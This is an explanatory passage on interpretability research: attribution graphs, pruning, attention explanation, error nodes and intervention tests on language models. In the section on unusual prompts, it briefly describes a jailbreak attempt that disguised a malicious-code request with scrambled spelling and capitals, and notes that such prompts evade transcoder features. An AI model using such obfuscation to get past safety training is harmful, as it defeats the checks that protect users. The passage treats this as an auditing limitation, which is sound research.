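In simple cases, a node's influence score matches the effect the graph predicts for switching that node off. Switching off "Dallas" reduces the input to "Texas" from 4 to 1, which reduces the edge from "Texas" to "Austin" from 2 to 0.5. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" disappears, and the second error node still contributes 1. The total input to "Austin" falls from 4 to 1.5, a drop of 62.5%. But if "Texas" has a threshold of 2, an input of 1 is too low to activate it, so the total input to "Austin" falls to 1, a drop of 75%.

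Negative edges cause a bigger discrepancy. Before normalizing, the researchers replace every edge with its absolute value, so strong suppression counts as much as strong promotion. If the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" were −1 instead of 1, the table would not change, but the two paths would partly cancel. Switching "Dallas" off would then lower the input to "Austin" only from 2 to 1.5, a drop of 25%. A high influence score therefore shows that a node is heavily involved, but the analyst has to check the signs of the edges to see whether the node helped or hindered the output.

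### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The pruning algorithm removes nodes first and edges second:

1. Calculate every node's influence on the output.
2. Sort the nodes by influence and keep those at the top of the list, up to 80% of the total.
3. Recalculate influence on the smaller graph. Score each edge by multiplying its normalized weight by the influence of the node it leads to. For an edge into an output node, use that token's probability instead.
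4. Sort the edges by score and keep those at the top, up to 98% of the total.

Ameisen and colleagues describe both thresholds as arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. With these settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, though the exact figures depend on prompt length.

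In the small example, the four influence scores add up to 1.5. "Dallas" and "Texas" account for 75% of that total. Adding the second error node would bring the figure to 92%, which is over the 80% threshold, so pruning removes both error nodes. In the remaining diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and both lead to "Austin". The diagram looks like a full explanation, although 37.5% of the influence originated in the removed nodes. In real graphs, the most influential error nodes survive pruning, like the one that feeds the "DA" feature, but the absence of error nodes from a pruned diagram doesn't mean that the CLT captured everything.

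This is why a pruned graph needs a score to go with it. Ameisen and colleagues use completeness, the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens and not from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. After pruning, they count the removed nodes as errors too. They report the effect of different thresholds for another invented name, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

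| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first nodes pruned contribute little to completeness. Removing 99 nodes, from 236 to 137, lowers completeness by 0.04, while removing only 28, from 55 to 27, lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. An analyst who wants a diagram of a few dozen nodes has to give up a substantial part of the explanation.

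The default graph for this prompt is unusually small. Ameisen and colleagues say that a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is still too much to take in at once. To make the simple diagrams in their papers, an analyst works by hand after pruning, selecting the interesting nodes and grouping similar ones into supernodes. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognize a prompt as a maths problem.

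### The Dallas graph

The best-known of these diagrams is the one for the Dallas prompt, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' simplified version, each name below stands for a group of features:

| Route | Steps |
|---|---|
| Finding the state | Dallas → Texas → say Austin |
| Finding the type of answer | capital → say a capital → say Austin |
| Shortcut | Dallas → say Austin |

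The first two routes combine at the end. The Texas features promote things connected with Texas, the "say a capital" features promote the names of capitals, and "Austin" fits both. An analyst can also use the full graph of a real prompt to calculate how much each route contributes, as in the example with invented numbers, where the route through "Texas" contributed 0.375 and the shortcut 0.25.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram on the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, pushing its activity below zero. They chose the labels and groups before the tests, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas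 features largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

These results fit the diagram's two separate routes. The changes in the model's answers are stronger evidence than the effects on directly connected features, because the way the researchers intervene guarantees some of those effects.

The researchers drew a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They used it to find the California features for the swap that changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph had the same structure as the first, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They also tried swapping in features for places that are not US states. Some of these swaps worked only with a stronger intervention, perhaps because the features fit less naturally into a mechanism for state capitals.

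The California swap reveals little about the shortcut, since it changed the answer without removing the direct path from Dallas.

### Circuit tracing outside Anthropic

At first, only Anthropic could produce these graphs, because there was no public software for computing them. The March 2025 papers came only with code for displaying them. On 29 May 2025, the company released the *circuit-tracer* library and a web interface hosted by Neuronpedia. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library while in Anthropic's fellowship programme, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), researchers could now trace circuits on supported models, annotate and share the graphs, and test hypotheses by changing feature values. The first examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

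The library made the method much easier to apply. Earlier open-source tools for feature circuits required the user to build a dataset and define a measure of success, and they handled models of up to 2 billion parameters. According to *circuit-tracer*, the new library needs only a prompt and works on models of up to 14 billion. Transcoders are often much larger than the models they describe, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them as needed. This lets it trace Gemma 2 2B on Google Colab's free processors, which have 15 GB of memory.

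By default, the library traces the scores of the most likely next tokens, but users can also choose to trace the difference between two scores. For example, one of the library's published graphs covers Gemma 2 2B's continuation of "The keys on the cabinet", where the verb has to agree with "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet". A user could trace the score for "are" minus the score for "is", which would focus the graph on agreement and filter out whatever promotes both verbs equally.

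On Neuronpedia, the same analysis requires no programming. The user types a prompt and receives a graph with tokens along one axis and layers along the other. Clicking on a node shows its strongest inputs and outputs and the text passages that most activate the feature. The user can then label the feature, pin it to a separate diagram and group it with others. The web address stores the finished diagram, so a colleague can open it and check each label against the underlying features.

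Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Neuronpedia users could run interventions from the graph page and generate graphs for Qwen3 4B. In 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs that include features for attention layers. The library can now also load Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, through a second backend that *circuit-tracer* describes as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient.

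With these tools, anyone can repeat a published analysis on an open model or check whether a graph changes when the prompt does. The software computes and prunes the graph automatically, but the user still has to work out what the features mean and which ones belong together.

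## Frozen attention patterns and what they leave unexplained

An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what information moved between token positions but not why the attention heads attended to those positions. This gap is small for some prompts, but for others the missing explanation is the one the analyst wanted.

### The two halves of an attention head

In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed how to study the two halves of an attention head separately. The QK half (for "query" and "key") determines which earlier positions the head reads from, and the OV half (for "output" and "value") determines what it copies from them.

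The QK half starts by computing a score for each pair of positions:

score(q, k) = x_q · W_QK x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the position that receives information, x_k is the residual stream at a position it could read from, and W_QK is a matrix belonging to the head. A function called softmax then turns the scores into the attention pattern:

A(q, k) = exp(score(q, k)) / Σⱼ exp(score(q, j))

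The weights for each receiving position add up to 1, so a head can read more from one position only by reading less from others. The OV half applies a second matrix to what the head reads and adds up the results:

output at q = Σₖ A(q, k) · W_OV xₖ

(These formulas leave out normalization, a scaling constant and the way models encode word order.)

The edges of an attribution graph follow only the last formula, with the attention pattern A fixed. If a feature affected the answer by raising an attention score, the graph has no edge for that effect. This may have happened even in the successful acronym example, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The word "National" has almost no influence in that graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected which tokens the attention heads attended to.

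Researchers freeze the attention patterns partly to keep the edges linear and partly to divide the problem in two. An analyst can first explain the output given the attention patterns, then explain the patterns themselves. The second task is harder because each attention score is a product of two vectors, one from each of two positions. Its causes are therefore pairs of features, one from each position, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features.

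### Two prompts where the graph misses the main step

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model completed it with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to "say Sally" features and to the output. It shows that the model copied the name, which a reader could have guessed from the prompt.

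Researchers already knew roughly, from very small models, how a model finds the right word to copy. These models contain induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and read from the token that came after it. Here the current token is "Aunt", and the earlier "Aunt" was followed by "Sally", so the head reads from "Sally". That matching happens in the QK half of attention, so the graph doesn't show it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that one might see this as a step back from earlier methods.

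The second prompt asked what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". In the graph, the answer comes from the "B" token and from a feature active on the tokens after "(b)". The graph does not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Looking further, the researchers found three features active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they mattered. The researchers could only guess how these features directed attention to option B.

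A graph with frozen attention would probably look much the same if the model had chosen "C" by mistake, except that a different letter would be copied. The same weakness is likely wherever the model mainly has to select something already in the prompt, such as the relevant passage of a document or one of two conflicting instructions.

Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on case studies in which attention was not central to the computation. They also found many cases where the missing attention patterns made their graphs "essentially useless". They did not publish a count but suspected that attention was decisive across a wide variety of prompts.

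### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Anthropic's reply came on 31 July 2025, when Kamath and colleagues published a method for explaining attention scores, which they call QK attribution. It starts by using a sparse dictionary to describe the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the feature's activity, plus a constant bias and an error:

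x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + bias + error

Substituting this sum for both x_q and x_k in the score formula and multiplying out gives a long list of terms. Most of them have the form

aᵢ · aⱼ · (vᵢ · W_QK vⱼ)

where feature *i* is active at the receiving position and feature *j* at the position it might read from. The number in brackets measures how well the two features match according to that head. A positive term raises the score and a negative term lowers it. Together with the terms for the bias and the errors, they add up to the score exactly. The analyst sorts the list by size and reads the top entries.

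A variant of the Sally prompt shows what such a list contains. The aunt's name is now "Mary Sue", the text breaks off after the second "Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". One large term pairs a "Mary" feature at the end of the prompt with a "token after *Mary*" feature on "Sue". Another pairs "name of aunt or uncle" features at both positions. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little, so the head appears to combine two separate tests. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification, because several other kinds of pair also contribute.

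QK attributions explain why a head read from a position, but the analyst first has to know which heads matter. An ordinary attribution graph adds up the effects of every route between two features, including routes through chains of heads in different layers. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. In a model with 16 heads per layer, a signal crossing ten layers could pass through any one head or bypass them all at each layer, which gives 17¹⁰ routes, or about two trillion.

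Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then pass through several heads side by side, but not through a chain of them. Each head's share of the edge, its "head loading", is

aₛ · aₜ · (vₜ · W_OV vₛ) · A(t, s)

where *s* is the source feature, *t* is the target feature, W_OV is that head's matrix and A(t, s) is its recorded attention weight between their positions.

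This solution gives up the main advantage of transcoders, which is that edges passing through an MLP are linear. Without that linearity, the edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only very close to the original prompt. The researchers also tried two designs that keep the transcoders and add features in the attention layers. In both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the results.

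### The cases that the new method reopened

For the Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads carrying "Sally" to the end of the text respond to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles. To test this, they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where those heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

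They also asked how "Sally" came to be marked as an aunt's name. A separate set of heads carried this information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", mostly by matching "first name" features with "title before a name" features. This goes beyond the textbook description of induction, in which the first step simply reads from the previous token.

The method only partly explains how the model answers the multiple-choice question. The heads that carry "B" to the output generally tend to read from correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, the model's choice changed. These results explain how the model located the option it had marked as correct. The "correct answer" features themselves seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with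 features for the words "World War II end" in the question. But error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens, so how the model recognized 1945 as correct remains mostly unexplained.

In the original papers, the researchers also traced the French sentence *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which Haiku completes with "grand". The graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but did not explain why one concept turned into its opposite. Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to trace these edges to a limited set of heads whose scores depend partly on "opposite" features at the end of the prompt. Inhibiting those features made the model repeat "petit" or produce words with a similar meaning, such as "faible".

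Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this. Although the features on "banana" that fed the answer were fairly similar in both cases, one set of attention heads read from "banana" when the stated colour matched and a different set did so when it did not. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in these heads' attention scores flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

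The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", again with no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first. A graph that merges all heads into one edge would hide this mechanism. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary because they do not yet know what range of properties these heads can check.

### What it adds to the work, and what is still missing

Kamath and colleagues don't report how large their new graphs are or how long they took to read, but both almost certainly increase. The graphs use a separate autoencoder at every layer, so they lose the shorter paths that cross-layer features provide. Each edge between positions also comes with a list of heads, and each head with a list of feature pairs. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, one head's score involves about 10,000 feature pairs.

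The analyst doesn't read all of these, but often has to look at more than one head. In the Sally experiment, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They think the number was so high because other heads compensate when one stops reading from the name. When they held the remaining attention patterns fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads.

The method also explains attention scores, but the information a head moves depends on the attention pattern. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If a pair of features adds 3 to all three scores, the weights stay the same, although that pair would be at or near the top of the list for each position. To explain why a head read from one position, the analyst has to compare it with the positions that received less weight. Kamath and colleagues compute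 the terms for every position, including negative terms, but have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects, so someone has to find them by hand.

The Sally analysis also leaves out word order. If a story mentions two aunts, the model should probably prefer the more recent one, but the analysis doesn't explain how it would do so. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the score calculation according to the distance between tokens. The researchers say QK attribution can extend to such models, but they describe it only for standard attention.

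All this evidence comes from a few prompts on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The interventions make the individual explanations credible, but the paper does not estimate how many of the previously useless graphs the method would make useful.

### Replacing the attention layers

Attention would be easier to explain if researchers could replace its heads with simpler units, as transcoders replace MLP neurons. Heads may be poor units for the same reason neurons are. A model can spread one attention behaviour across several heads, and one head can take part in many behaviours, which researchers call attention superposition.

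In *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic report that preceded the July paper, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe evidence for it in the 18-layer research model. They trained a dictionary whose features could move information through any combination of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

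The same group tried to train a complete replacement for an attention layer, made of many simple heads. Some of these heads were interpretable, but the group could not resolve the training problems and concluded that the approach was probably possible but not easy. A narrower attempt to reproduce only the attention patterns also fell short. About a thousand features, all related to induction, contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, no matter how many features the researchers allowed.

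The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has taken replacement further. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce Lorsa, a trained substitute for an attention layer, and apply it to Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B. Each Lorsa unit reads a single number from every earlier position, averages these numbers with weights given by an attention pattern, and writes the result in a single direction. Only a small share of the units are active at any position. The team reports cleaner and more specific versions of known behaviours, including induction.

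Lorsa splits what an attention layer moves into many units, but groups of units share the attention patterns that determine where the layer reads. The example settings in OpenMOSS's software documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, use 65,536 units but only 16 attention patterns for one layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, so 4,096 units share each pattern. Users can choose more patterns, but this makes the layer larger. However many they choose, an analyst still needs something like QK attribution to explain a pattern.

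With Lorsa for attention and transcoders for the MLPs, researchers can replace every layer of a model. The 2025 version of the Lorsa paper did this for a two-layer model and recovered the induction circuit, but the model was too limited to show much else. OpenMOSS introduced "complete replacement models" for larger networks in February 2026, according to its software library, *Llamascopium*. Two months later, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia users could generate attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. Clicking an attention node shows the features and feature pairs that contributed most to where it attended.

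This improved access. In 2025, a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations had noted that nobody had yet reproduced the attention extension on open models. But the Neuronpedia announcement contains no accuracy figures, which matter because replacing every layer introduces reconstruction errors from attention as well as from the MLPs, and Anthropic had abandoned similar designs because errors accumulated.

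### Changing the model, or doing without a replacement

Another way to simplify attention is to retrain the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a switch to every connection between token positions and train the model to turn off as many connections as possible while keeping its prediction loss near the original. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, with only slightly higher losses. In graphs made with cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2, explaining the edges then took about 16 times fewer position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads.

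These results come from short texts, 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. The explanations apply to the retrained, sparse model, which performs about as well as the original on most of the benchmarks tested but might reach its answers differently. An auditor could rely on these explanations only if the developer deployed the sparse model.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that leaves the model unchanged and trains no dictionary. ACC++ starts from a head that attends strongly to some position. It splits the head's input by which earlier component wrote it and which direction of W_QK it lies along. It then removes the most important pieces one by one, recalculating softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the explanation, and ACC++ repeats the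 process for the heads that wrote them. Because it uses the weights after softmax, it accounts for the competition between positions that QK attributions leave to manual inspection.

ACC++ produces small graphs. For sentences in which the model has to name the right one of two people, the average graph for Gemma 2 2B had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the method's predecessor. A language model labelled the edges automatically, and the test of each label was whether it fit the edge's strongest examples better than it fit random text. Only 31% of edges in Gemma 2 2B had labels that passed this basic test, compared with 63% in the much smaller GPT-2 Small. ACC++ also treats each MLP layer as a single node, so it doesn't show the kind of step that transcoders were designed to reveal, such as "Dallas" activating "Texas".

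Researchers who use circuit tracing generally still freeze attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does so with the *circuit-tracer* library, as do *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) for Gemma 3 4B and *DifFRACT* (2026) for diffusion models, which generate images. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey from September, lists attention routing as something standard attribution graphs don't explain. Anyone reading such a graph should be wary when its strongest path runs straight from a word in the prompt to the same word in the output, as with "Sally" and "B", because the reason the model chose that word may lie in the attention patterns.

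## Error nodes and tests of whether the graph matches the model

Error nodes mark the places in an attribution graph where the transcoder failed, and they show how much of the computation is still unexplained. The graph also leaves out the reasons for attention patterns, but these omissions are not marked. Error nodes don't show whether the explained part is true of the original model, so researchers test this by changing features and checking whether the model responds as the graph predicts.

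### Why a path stops at an error node

An error node represents the part of one MLP output that the CLT fails to reconstruct, and there is nearly always some such part. Even 30 million features are too few to cover every concept that Claude 3.5 Haiku might represent, and the sparsity penalty limits the use of extra features for small details.

In the original model, the MLP computes the missing part from the residual stream, which carries information from earlier layers and other tokens. But the software calculates the error by subtraction, which gives only the missing part's size, direction and location, and not its origin. An analyst who traces a path backwards from the output therefore has to stop at the error node. The path omits whatever came before, possibly including the word in the prompt that decided the answer. Ameisen and colleagues call the unobserved mechanisms "dark matter".

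### The completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies them to whole conversations, defines both. Completeness, the score given earlier for pruned graphs, has the formula

completeness = Σₜ I(t) · (1 − e(t)) / Σₜ I(t)

Here I(t) is the influence of node *t* on the output, and e(t) is the share of that node's input that comes from error nodes. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that travels all the way from the prompt through features. In an unpruned graph, it equals the combined influence of the token nodes, because every path starts at either a token node or an error node.

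In the small graph with invented numbers, "Dallas" is the only token node and has an influence of 0.625, so the replacement score is 0.625. "Texas" and "Austin" each get a quarter of their input from an error node, so the completeness score is 0.75 however the two nodes are weighted.

The replacement score is lower because losses multiply along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from features and tokens, a two-step path keeps 0.8² = 64% of its influence and a four-step path keeps 0.8⁴ = 41%. This helps to explain the scores that Ameisen and colleagues report for the "telephone" prompt, where replacement is the share of influence traced back to the input tokens:

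| Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Small example with invented numbers | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| "Telephone" prompt, CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| "Telephone" prompt, per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two kinds of transcoder account for almost the same share of each node's input, so the CLT's much higher replacement score probably comes mostly from its shorter paths. Shorter paths are an advantage if the extra steps in the per-layer graph are repetitions, but if the CLT has skipped steps that the original model takes, that mistake raises its score.

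Scores from different projects are hard to compare. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Both are much higher than Anthropic's scores for the "telephone" prompt, even though Draye and colleagues' CLTs left 20–30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, while Anthropic's largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The models and prompts differ, so the higher scores don't show that the newer CLTs are better. Scores can also vary with length. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, both scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six, but the cause is not established.

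Neuronpedia also uses those two names for a stricter measurement. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), its scores for a hand-made diagram count only the features that the user has grouped. A low score for such a diagram may mean that the user left out many features rather than that the transcoder was poor.

Neither score depends on whether anyone understands the features. A feature with a wrong or missing label still counts as explained. Ameisen and colleagues consider the gap between their labels and what the features represent another major source of error. Their labels are usually too coarse to predict exactly when a feature will be active.

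### Why unusual prompts are the worst case

Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a malicious program but disguised the request with scrambled spelling and erratic capital letters. The model refused. The graph contained refusal features at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The researchers could see that the model was going to refuse but couldn't trace what in the request had caused the refusal.

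Researchers train a CLT to minimize its average error over a large body of text, so patterns that are rare in that text have little effect on training, and the CLT may have no features for them. Haiku's average reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to the error on a prompt unlike the training text, and an analyst has to check the scores for that prompt. This makes auditing harder, because people trying to get around a model's safety training often write strange prompts on purpose.

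### What a graph omits when a feature stays inactive

A graph at least shows its error nodes, but by default it omits inactive features, because a feature with zero activity has edges of zero weight. Omitting most of the millions of inactive features on a prompt loses nothing, but sometimes the model behaves as it does because something switched a feature off.

Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model replied with an apology that it could not find a record of him. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. Features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and the assistant switched this group on, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened it. Saying that it can't answer is apparently the model's default.

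The model answered "Basketball" when asked the same question about Michael Jordan. Features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, leaving them inactive or weaker. A standard graph of "Basketball" could show how Jordan's name led to the sport, but it would not show why the model answered instead of apologizing.

The researchers found the suppression because they compared the two prompts and traced the "can't answer" features themselves. Ameisen and colleagues expect such contrasting pairs to be important in many analyses. But the analyst has to think of the alternative behaviour first, whereas one attraction of attribution graphs is that an analyst can explore them without a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues raise the possibility of a more automatic search, which would switch off active features one at a time and record which inactive ones come on.

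Inactive features also matter when the model gets something wrong. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. To explain this mistake, an analyst has to explain why the model didn't decline to answer. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, so recognizing his name may have been enough to suppress the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited the "known answer" features, the model eventually declined to answer.

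### Changing a feature in the original model

An explanation from a graph applies first to the replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a philosophical critique, compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, where a finding in one species may not hold in another. It also points out that matching outputs is only a behavioural test. Interventions provide better evidence because researchers observe their effect in the original model, even though the features come from the transcoder.

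Cross-layer features complicate these experiments. A feature at layer 3 may write to layers 3, 4, 5 and beyond. What it writes to layer 4 may represent something the original model computes from layer 3's output. If a researcher added the feature's vectors at every layer during a normal run, the model would compute the layer 4 effect itself and also receive it from the added vector, so the effect would be counted twice.

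Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. They run the model normally and record the MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a range of layers, change the feature's activity and calculate how this would alter the recorded MLP outputs in that range.
3. They hold the MLP outputs in the range at the altered values, let the later MLP layers respond freely and keep all attention patterns at their recorded values.

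Some effects within the range of layers covered by an intervention are certain before the experiment begins. Suppose the graph has the chain "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin", and a researcher inhibits "Dallas" over a range that reaches the layer where "Texas" reads its input. The direct effect on "Texas" is the change in the "Dallas" feature multiplied by the same fixed weight that the graph uses, so "Texas" has to fall by the predicted amount even if the rest of the graph is wrong. The informative results are whether "say Austin" also falls and whether the model changes its answer, because these effects occur beyond the range.

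Swapping the Texas features for California features is useful evidence because the method does not guarantee that Claude 3.5 Haiku will then answer "Sacramento". The model gives that answer only if its later layers use the California features in roughly the way the graph suggests.

Even so, such a test checks only the broad outline of a graph. The researchers usually change a whole group of features, try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They often have to set features below zero, or far above their usual activity, to change the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues think this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism. The experiments also keep attention patterns at their recorded values, so they can't reveal effects that work by changing which tokens a head attends to.

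A suitable control would show whether any equally large disturbance has the same effect. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes one in which the researcher changes the same number of randomly chosen features that are unrelated to the concept but spread over the layers in the same way.

Some interventions gave results that the graphs did not predict. In the Michael Jordan prompt, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should make the model add 6 and 6 and give an answer ending in 2, but it answered 91.

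A failed intervention doesn't necessarily prove a graph wrong, because several features can do the same job. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) tested public models by switching off one CLT feature at a time. On average, only about 185 features for Gemma 2 2B and 255 for Llama 3.2 1B had any effect, which the paper attributes to redundancy. Single-feature tests can therefore miss a mechanism that switching off a group would reveal, though a group test doesn't show which of its features matter.

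### How well graphs predict interventions

Case studies can't show how often a graph's predictions hold, so Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much switching off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts changed the model's output probabilities. The influence score predicted these changes better than direct edges to the output did, and both predicted them better than the feature's activity alone. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep when pruning.

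They then compared the influence the graph assigned to one feature over another with how much the second feature's activity changed when they switched off the first. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the graph ranked the effects perfectly by size and 0 means it had no predictive value. Few pairs had a strong influence in the graph but no measured effect, or a weak influence but a large effect.

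The graphs are thus a fairly good guide to which features affect which. But the test ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, since influence scores have no sign, and a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effect sizes are right. Some of the agreement may also be automatic, because each experiment patched a range of three layers, and direct effects within that range have to match.

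A more demanding test compares the local replacement model with the original as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in both and measured how the residual stream responded at each later layer. One layer after the change, the two responses had a normalized squared error of about 0.4 and a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

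The two figures are consistent with vectors of equal length, for which the normalized squared error is 2 − 2 × cosine, or 0.4 when the cosine is 0.8. One layer later, the replacement model therefore seems to get the strength of the response about right, and most of the mismatch is in its direction.

As errors compound over more layers, the direction becomes steadily less accurate and the strength can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalization denominators causes much of the error in strength, because the original model rescales a growing disturbance and the replacement model doesn't. Larger dictionaries gave slightly less accurate directions and larger errors in strength. Per-layer transcoders performed about as well on direction and had a smaller squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly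 faster.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies, but the case studies are a less strict test. A case study succeeds if the right group of features rises or falls and the answer changes sensibly, while the comparison of residual streams checks whether every number matches. A graph may therefore be right about the main steps but unreliable for predicting exactly how changing an early feature will affect activations many layers later.

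### The same output by different steps

These mismatches raise the question of mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement model reaches its output by the same steps as the original. Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the steps match. Two programs can sort the same list correctly using different procedures, and someone who studied only one would get the wrong idea of how the other works.

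Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, shows how a transcoder can go wrong in this way. The original network takes a list of numbers and makes each one positive. It does this with two simple units per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On varied data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training examples. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this whole list and produced its whole answer. The original network processes that list like any other, so the transcoder had memorized something the original had not.

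Sparsity favours memorization because handling the list properly takes three active features, one for each 1, while memorizing it takes only one. The extra feature appeared only when the training data contained repetition and training penalized active features. Both conditions are common when researchers train transcoders on language models. Licences, famous quotations and standard forms occur many times in ordinary text.

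Olah suggests a possible remedy based on the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original network, each output depends only on its own input. On the repeated list, the memorizing transcoder makes each of the first three outputs depend on all three inputs. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

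This removed the memorized feature in the toy network. Calculating the full tables for a language model would take an enormous amount of compute, but a less demanding version compares how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small random changes. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doesn't expect a good transcoder to match the Jacobian perfectly. If a network spreads each concept over many neurons that also represent other concepts, some of its Jacobian is interference that a transcoder should leave out.

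### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A per-layer transcoder has limited room to differ from the original model's computation, because it has to produce each layer's output from that layer's own input. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can differ more, since a feature at layer 1 can write directly to the output of layer 10 even if the original model needed several intermediate steps to produce the same effect.

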